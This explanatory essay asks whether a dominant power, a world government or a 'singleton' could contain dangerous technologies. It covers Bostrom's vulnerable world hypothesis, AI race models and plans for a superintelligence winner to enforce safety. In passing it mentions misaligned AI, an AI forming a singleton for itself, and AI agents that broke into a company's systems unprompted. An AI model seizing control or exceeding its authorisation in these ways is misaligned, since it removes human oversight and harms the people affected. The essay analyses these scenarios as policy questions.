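# Could a Dominant Power or a World Government Protect the World from Dangerous Technology?

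## What is the difference between a hegemon, a singleton and a world government?

Philosophers and political thinkers have long proposed that a single authority, able to enforce rules everywhere on Earth, could protect humanity from war and from technologies that one careless or hostile actor might use to ruin everyone. That authority might be a state far more powerful than any other, or a government that states create by agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) finds the wish for political unity in early Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought, and lists weapons of mass destruction among the modern reasons for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a newer reason for such an authority with his vulnerable world hypothesis, the conjecture that some inventions may destroy civilization unless extraordinary measures prevent it. Much of the recent writing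 concerns artificial intelligence.

Hegemony, empire, unipolarity, world government and singleton refer to different kinds of global power, though people who discuss these proposals often use the words as synonyms. The differences affect what the evidence can show. For instance, the record of British or American dominance is evidence about strong states surrounded by other armed states, but it is much weaker evidence about an authority that nobody could resist.

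### Strong states among other states

International relations scholars usually start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. States under anarchy still trade, keep treaties and form alliances. Even Thomas Hobbes, often cited in support of the bleakest view of world politics, thought leagues between states lawful and "profitable for the time they last", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But no higher body has the power to make two governments stop fighting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. They involved at least 13 states, among them India and Pakistan, and Cambodia and Thailand. Without such a body, each state has to provide its own security, and the weapons it buys may frighten its neighbours into buying more.

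Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, use the word strictly for material resources. In the definition they adopt, a pole is a state that has an especially large share of the world's capabilities and excels in all of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and the competence of its institutions. They report that scholars broadly agree the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one, the United States, by the 1990s. In 2006 the United States produced over a quarter of world output and accounted for 46 per cent of world military spending.

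Having resources is different from having influence. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, the book that grew out of the article, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth add that even a unipolar state may fail to get the outcomes it prefers.

Whether the world is still unipolar depends partly on what counts as a pole. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that it is still unipolar. Their opponents replied, in Foreign Affairs' *Brooks and Wohlforth and Their Critics*, that a state has never needed rough parity with the leader to count as a pole, citing Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as examples. The gap in military spending has narrowed. A SIPRI fact sheet (2026) puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, a third of the world total of $2,887 billion, and China's at an estimated $336 billion, or about 12 per cent. China's share in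 2006 was 4 per cent. The two shares come from different editions of the data, so the comparison is rough, but a change that large is unlikely to be an artefact.

A hegemon is a strong state that uses its strength to set and enforce the main rules among states, while the others remain independent and armed. The United States since 1945 is the usual example. World Politics Review's *Hegemony Might Not Be All It's Cracked Up to Be* distinguishes benevolent hegemony, as when Washington helped to found the institutions of the liberal international order, from coercive hegemony, as when a hegemon uses force against so-called rogue states. One state can practise both. Neither kind ends anarchy among states. *Is America an Empire?* (Groh and Lockhart 2015) illustrates this with China, which was free to copy parts of the American economic model, compete with the United States, and perhaps one day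 undermine the American position.

An empire exerts tighter control than a hegemon. Groh and Lockhart follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that an empire's core has military and fiscal control over every part of its periphery. The core tolerates local governments but props them up or coerces them, and it works through intermediaries to secure obedience, tribute and troops. The Soviet Union's hold on eastern Europe during the Cold War comes close to this description. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, argue that in an empire, divide and rule by the core replaces balancing, in which independent states combine against a strong rival.

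The same country can act as a hegemon towards some states and as an empire towards others. Groh and Lockhart classify American support for the Contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s, as imperial. Nexon and Wright judged that the United States was, on the whole, less imperial in 2007 than it had been during the Cold War.

### World government

A world government is a public authority that can make and enforce laws over all states or all people. None has ever existed. The United Nations comes closest, but it is still far from one. Its Security Council can legally order binding measures, but any of the five permanent members can veto them, and the UN has no army of its own.

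The classic proposals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, differ widely in how much force they would leave to the members. In the early fourteenth century, Dante wanted one monarch over all kings. He argued that two equal rulers in a dispute need a third party with jurisdiction over both. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a federation of the princes of Europe with a permanent congress to judge their quarrels. If a member defied the congress, all the others would make war on it at common expense. The armies would stay national, but no prince could lawfully leave the alliance.

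In 1795, Immanuel Kant distinguished a world republic from a federation of free states that would only secure each member's freedom and would have no state-like power. He thought the republic was unattainable in his time and recommended the federation. Kant's federation is not a world government by the definition above. Saint-Pierre's is a borderline case, and it covered only one continent. People who argue for or against "world government" may have any of these in mind. The objection that Dante's emperor might become a tyrant has little force against a league with no troops, where the more likely problem is that members ignore it.

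### Singleton

Bostrom coined the broader term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

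The definition does not specify who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines that people might hardly notice such a machine in daily life, because it might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave them alone. A singleton could also contain many independent groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, provided that none of them could overturn the singleton itself.

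Bostrom's strangest example of a singleton has no ruler. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can monitor and punish breaches, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to make the whole society act towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. This stretches the word "agency" a long way, and Bostrom acknowledges that he is using it in a broad sense. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons puts the requirement more loosely, saying that humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

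For Bostrom, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. His first example is an arms race. He also thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though one can use the concept without accepting that forecast.

Bostrom describes world government as one of many types of singleton, but by his own definition some world governments would not be singletons. If member states kept nuclear weapons and could use them to secede, a world government could make laws for everyone and still be unable to prevent threats to its supremacy. Bostrom similarly notes that a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. An argument that requires a singleton, for example because only complete enforcement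 would stop some weapon, therefore does not automatically support a weaker kind of world government.

### Terms from the debates on weapons and AI

A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it in 2014, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that a country might in principle gain one through economic growth as well as military strength. Having the advantage does not by itself create a singleton, because its holder might choose not to use it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the technology required depends on the period, since what would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use today. It adds that the ability to dominate the world may be much harder to gain than the ability to wreck it.

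Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. States seek it by putting warheads on submarines, on mobile launchers and in scattered silos, so that an attacker could not be confident of destroying them all. A country with this capability could do ruinous damage to a much stronger country that attacked its territory.

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems improve AI systems. It would take AI from AGI, which matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Writers call a gradual version a soft takeoff and an abrupt one a hard takeoff. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) illustrates a hard takeoff with a fictional android that works with its creators through repeated cycles of redesign until it is close to superintelligent. An intelligence explosion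 matters for questions of world power because a small early lead might become a very large one.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If it became powerful enough, the country that built it would not be in charge, however far ahead of its rivals that country was.

### Where the United States stands

The arrangements compare as follows. The entries for world government vary most, because the proposals do.

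| Arrangement | Who decides | Do others keep independent force? | Is exit possible? | How permanent is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy with several great powers | Each state for itself | Yes | There is nothing to leave | Power shifts with growth and war |
| Unipolarity | Each state for itself, one with far more weight | Yes | There is nothing to leave | Until others catch up |
| Hegemony | The hegemon sets the main rules; others run their own affairs | Yes | Yes, at a price | While the hegemon keeps its lead and its will |
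| Empire | The core, through local intermediaries | Little | By revolt, or if the core lets go | Until revolt, defeat or withdrawal |
| World government | A common public authority | Little in a world state, much in a loose federation | Depends on its constitution | Members could reform, dissolve or overthrow it, unless it is also a singleton |
| Singleton | One agency at the highest level, human or not | None that could threaten it | Only if the singleton allows it | Possibly without end |

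Today's United States fits somewhere in the second and third rows, though scholars disagree about how well. It does not belong in the last, because it lacks the power to prevent threats to its supremacy. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states with an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia has more than 5,000 of the total, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, about as many as the United States. The broadcaster DW reports that China, which has far fewer at around 620, paraded weapons in September 2025 that showed for the first time that it can launch from land, sea and air. An American government that tried to disarm either country would risk losing its own cities.

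A dominant power faces obstacles besides nuclear weapons. Ikenberry and colleagues noted, when the American lead in military spending was larger than it is now, that other powers could contest US forces in or near their own homelands. They still described the United States as the only state able to project major military power globally. A state can hold that position and still be far from able to overcome all resistance.

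The United States also lacks Bostrom's second power, control over the major features of the domain. It cannot tax the citizens of China or settle the border between Russia and Ukraine by decree. Of the six conflicts between states that SIPRI counted in 2025, the United States was a party to one, fighting alongside Israel against Iran. A singleton would not need to fight wars against other states, because no other state would have the forces to oppose it.

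### Would it work, could it happen, and should anyone want it?

A single authority raises three questions that have to be answered separately: whether it would reduce the danger from war and technology, whether it could come about, and whether it would be acceptable, both to live under and to bring about by the means available. A universal tyranny might suppress every dangerous weapon and still be a catastrophe for the people living under it, and there might be no way to establish a constitution that everyone would welcome.

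When Jean-Jacques Rousseau commented on Saint-Pierre's proposed European federation in 1756, he separated its merits from the means of establishing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he granted that the plan was perfectly rational and that the federation would last forever if it existed for a single day. But he did not believe the princes of Europe would agree to it, and thought only a revolution could establish it. Because of the harm such a revolution might do, he would not say whether the federation was more to be desired or feared.

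## Why might dangerous technology call for a single authority?

Saint-Pierre and Kant wanted to stop states from making war on one another. The atomic bomb gave people a further reason to want an authority above states, because a war might now end civilization. The EA Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces the idea to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech in the House of Lords. Russell asked whether a scientific society could survive or was bound to destroy itself, and said the world had to abolish war, not just make it rare. Bostrom later extended the worry from nuclear weapons to inventions in general, including some that would be dangerous in the hands of private individuals.

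### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn a black ball so far to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

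He illustrates this luck with nuclear fission. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Suppose instead that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned physics, thousands of expelled students would have wondered why. Once the secret was out, the authorities would have had to confiscate glass and batteries while cities were being destroyed.

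Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch their people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

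Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A death toll of 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

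### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so states would need preventive policing that could intercept them while they were still preparing an attack. If one attack could kill billions, as with an engineered pathogen, every state would need such policing, and some might refuse out of respect for privacy. The world would then also need global governance to compel those states.

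A "safe first strike" is a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a technology gives powerful actors a reason to use it destructively. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure second-strike capability, partly because of missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, and each would have known that the other knew this. Two governments with ordinary motives might then have gone to war out of fear. Better policing at home would not have helped, and might have made things worse, since states with firm control of their populations are better at raising taxes and armies. Preventing such a war would require a body above the states that could ban the weapons, inspect every country and perhaps keep a small arsenal in case a state cheated.

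In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from many actors who each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Each country would gain by burning fuel while others cut back, so global governance is again the main remedy. Ubiquitous surveillance is unnecessary here because emissions build up slowly, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

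A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden physical hazard. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly showed that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of six megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom's pure case is an imagined particle physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting the Earth into "strange matter".

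A single authority offers little protection against this last kind. Bostrom defines a Type-0 disaster as one that well-coordinated actors would also have caused, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. A world government could make the same mistake. At most, it could stop less cautious laboratories from going ahead if a cautious one discovered the hazard in time.

Bostrom bases his case for stronger government on the other three kinds, and he does not insist that such a government rest on consent. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency would in theory be enough. The authority would need to settle only the problems that threaten devastation. It could leave most other matters to the states, provided that no state kept the means to defy it on those problems.

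### Surveillance of everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have their own sensors. Bostrom reckons that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output, and the savings from preventing ordinary crime might more than cover it.

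Accuracy could be a bigger problem than cost. If one person in a million is a plotter, a system that wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent people will flag about 100 of them for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter.

Bostrom concedes that the system could help despots resist rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people timid and conventional. A world government might be remote from the people it ruled, and if a harmful ideology took hold in it, political progress might end permanently. He says he does not try to weigh these dangers against the benefits.

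Bostrom considers such a system before any black ball appears because there might be no time to build one afterwards. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A state could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government might switch it fully on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could use the data, and leaves open how well this would work in practice.

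### Twenty actors or one

Simple arithmetic also illustrates the case for having fewer independent actors. Suppose that 20 actors possess a dangerous technology, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all of them avoid one for 50 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000 (20 actors times 50 years), or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. With one actor, it is about 5 per cent.

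The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the risks are independent. If all 20 used the same design with the same hidden flaw, they might fail together or not at all, and 20 would be little more dangerous than one. The true figure could also be higher, because rivals may frighten one another into taking risks that none would take alone.

The calculation also assumes that all the actors are equally careful. Suppose that 19 of them each have a 0.01 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in any year, and one has a 1 per cent risk. The chance of catastrophe over 50 years is about 45 per cent, and disarming the careless actor would cut it to about 9 per cent. Dealing with that one actor would bring most of the benefit and would be a far smaller task than ruling the world.

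Finally, the monopolist must be no more reckless than the others were. If its yearly risk were 2 per cent, perhaps because nobody could criticise or restrain it, the world would be about as badly off as with 20 ordinary actors. Even at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. A single authority therefore gives the world more time, but to keep it safe in the long run, the authority would have to use that time to lower the yearly risk.

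### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why having more people who can each act alone can lead to worse decisions, even if everyone means well. Suppose several scientists could each publish a discovery, and publication would do more harm than good. Each scientist estimates the value of publishing, with some error. The discovery stays secret only if they all decide against publishing, so the most optimistic scientist in effect decides for everyone.

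If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of the step is −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16 per cent. The chance that someone goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four people and about 97 per cent with 20.

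Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, for example, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released some, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they became the country's most hated pest.

The curse does not by itself call for a single ruler, because a group can also avoid it by voting. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation hold back from acting alone. One way to follow it is to let an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, decide for everyone. This removes the bias towards action, but in the example the tallest person would still wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. A majority vote is safer on these numbers. With five people and the same error rate, a majority would wrongly go ahead only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if each were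 free to act alone.

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back without a government making them. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. Restraint is harder to arrange between countries. If researchers only have to obey their national laws, the country with the most favorable view of the research will permit it, and the unilateralist's curse will recur among countries. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project, a deliberate change to the climate, with consequences for the whole world. Four agree to be bound by a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. A voting rule cannot stop the fifth nation unless somebody enforces it.

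The same mathematics counts against requiring everyone's consent. When any member of a group can block a good proposal, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. The paper's example is the veto in the UN Security Council. A world body that gave every state a veto would have this problem on a larger scale.

Critics have questioned how often the curse does harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear their principle would have done good in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the historical record: people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed,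 and past societies may have been so deferential that a little unilateralism corrected the balance. Neither explanation would be very reassuring if a single failure could kill a billion people.

Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes that the curse afflicts agents simply because they are agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that people who understand their situation can protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of their model, a person should go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. But to protect themselves this way, people need to know roughly how many others could act and to trust them to be equally cautious.

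### A race between developers

Competition can make actors more numerous and less careful. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world example of a first-strike vulnerability. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race.

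In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

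Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. They derive other formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

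| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but not when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When capability matters this much (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

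Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is always safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. If teams do have information, then at full enmity it is safer for them to know only their own capability. But when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities. This complicates the usual hope that openness between rivals will make a race safer.

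By the model's logic, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would have no reason to skimp on it. This is a clear argument for monopoly, but it assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. A monopolist that did not know how to make its AI safe could proceed with care and still cause a disaster.

Rivals can also lower the risk without a monopoly. Among five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, with µ still at 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which depend on agreement among the rivals.

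### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2018, when Bostrom released the paper ahead of journal publication. He noted that many people in technology thought it was becoming easier for small groups to do great damage through means such as guns, germs and computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the unilateralist's curse paper and had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors but found none. Weapons had become enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but the heavier ones need large support teams.

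This is a good objection to the claim that the world is already growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about what some future discovery might do. In the story of the easy bomb, a chart of damage by individuals would have stayed flat until somebody published the method. But a hypothesis like this is very hard to test, and a flat record doesn't support it either.

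Hanson also complained that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. He invoked the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". One can imagine unlikely disasters that more government would prevent and others that it would cause, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom's defence is that he claims only to have found one important reason among several. That is fair, but it means that his paper alone doesn't show that the world needs a single authority.

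In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim warns that technologies that are harmless individually may accumulate until civilization depends on too many of them. This danger requires neither a malicious actor nor a black ball. If a system needs all its parts and each can fail independently, its chance of failure is one minus the product of the parts' chances of survival, the same calculation as for the 20 actors. With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost them. A modern farm may need satellites, microchips and distant servers, which may fail for every farm at once.

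The argument assumes that designers of at least one critical system will keep choosing efficiency over resilience, that growth will not make spare capacity cheap, and that some weaknesses will stay hidden. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, so the trend is not inevitable. Surveillance would do little about fragility because there is no culprit to catch. A world authority could require backups, but engineers tend to plan for the faults they expect, and the authority would be another single point of failure.

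The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes two steps to take before anyone builds a panopticon, one of which is to map the space of possible technologies so that researchers can find the black balls and avoid them. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part. To those who think such a map is impossible, he replies that experts have often declared impossible what engineers achieved within decades. But a detailed map of ways to destroy civilization would itself be dangerous, for the same reason that Szilard could not explain his fears to his colleagues. It also would not stop anyone determined to develop the technologies marked as dangerous.

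The other approach is to study would-be destroyers and reduce their number. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism creates many of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. He cites the novel and the scholarly literature on totalitarianism but no data on actual attackers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

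Bostrom's paper partly answers this second proposal. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user to devastate civilization or many thousands. Because that range is so wide, Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing people would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Ćirković counters that even this would give the world more time, and that some weapons probably need a minimum number of people working together.

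## How would the first society to gain a decisive advantage enforce safety?

Bostrom's paper on vulnerable worlds allows that a dominant enough superpower could, in theory, impose safety on everyone else. Several writers on AI have suggested how a state or company might reach that position. It would build superintelligence first, then use its new power to stop others from building dangerous systems. The argument has five premises:

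1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. The first to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The winner will keep control of what it has built.
4. The winner will use its advantage to stop unsafe projects elsewhere.
5. The winner will go on doing so for as long as the danger lasts.

All five have to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 33 per cent.

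Supporters rarely defend the premises one by one. Mateusz, in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong written at the research group Convergence Analysis, makes this complaint about the case for an American race to superintelligence. It conflates the claims that superintelligence is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the country could build it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing is the best option even after rivals react. Someone could accept the first two claims and still expect a race to end badly.

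### From Bostrom to Amodei

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. He thought a human organisation might hold back because of the downsides, doubts about success or disagreements among its members. An AI acting for itself might be less likely to hold back. The winner could therefore be a state, a company or an AI, and safety might not be among its goals.

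Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has discussed a narrower plan, in which the developers of the first powerful AI use it to do something drastic that prevents anyone else from building a misaligned one. He calls this a "pivotal act." His usual example is having the AI destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He means this to illustrate the scale required and does not recommend it. A pivotal act need not create a government, but if factories could still make new chips, someone would have to destroy those too.

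Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to nations in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence well ahead of China. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and other adversaries and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power backed the rules.

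Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty between equal powers "fanciful". In the 1980s, the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. Cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough. A country that accepted the deal he proposes could also start a secret project, but his proposal relies on the winner being too far ahead for that to matter.

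Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also in 2024. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would threaten them with its military superiority and offer them a share in the benefits of AI, until even the worst of them were better off giving up the competition. Giving up might end their most dangerous projects, but the plan's stated purpose is to promote democracy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand.

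Amodei wrote more about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. The Decoder reports that he advocates using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but wants democracies to use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. On autonomous weapons and AI in military strategy, his main worry is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements. The essay pays more attention to limits on what the winners may do than the passage on the entente did.

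*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups such views as the "dominance doctrine". In its starkest form, the winner uses threats or war to stop every other AI programme, which makes its dominance permanent. Supporters who prefer diplomacy are generally not confident that the democracies will win, but they argue that the democracies have to try because somebody else will.

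The belief that somebody else will build superintelligence is open to question. In 2026, Quartz summarised Amodei's view as that the prize is too attractive to trust anyone in the race to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They fear that American talk of a race could provoke one.

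### The instruments of enforcement

The mildest method is to control the supply of chips. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a country with influence over the suppliers can slow a rival without acting on its territory. But it has to keep the restrictions in place, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its own, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could make adequate chips itself anyway, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. Chip controls might therefore delay a determined great power but are unlikely to stop it.

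Inspectors would need a way to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary computing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is feasible as long as such a project needs the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could supplement remote surveillance.

Inspectors may also learn military secrets, which is one reason states rarely agree to arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that control works best when inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition well. A superintelligence project might meet both if states kept it away from the computers their armed forces use.

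This advantage may not last. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a system that needed a million chips at the start would need about 1,000 after ten years and only one after 20. An authority that began by watching a few huge buildings would end up watching everyone's computers, much as in Bostrom's panopticon.

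Sabotage requires detailed knowledge of the target. Writing in 2025, Mateusz gives the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. It took years to prepare, and much of the work was gathering intelligence and arranging for the attack to succeed, which is harder to automate than writing code. China would be a harder target than Iran, because it has more and better-educated technical staff and would have every reason to guard its AI programme. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems although nobody had told them to, so the hacking itself may now be easier to automate than Mateusz supposed. But a closely guarded state programme would still be much harder to attack than a company.

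For threats of force to work, a country must be able to win without intolerable losses, and other countries must believe that it would attack. Against a nuclear power, winning this way means overcoming its deterrent. Mateusz doubts that the United States would carry out such threats. It did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when each was acquiring or building up a nuclear arsenal. These cases are some evidence for that view, but the winner in Aschenbrenner's scenario would face much less danger of retaliation than American presidents did then.

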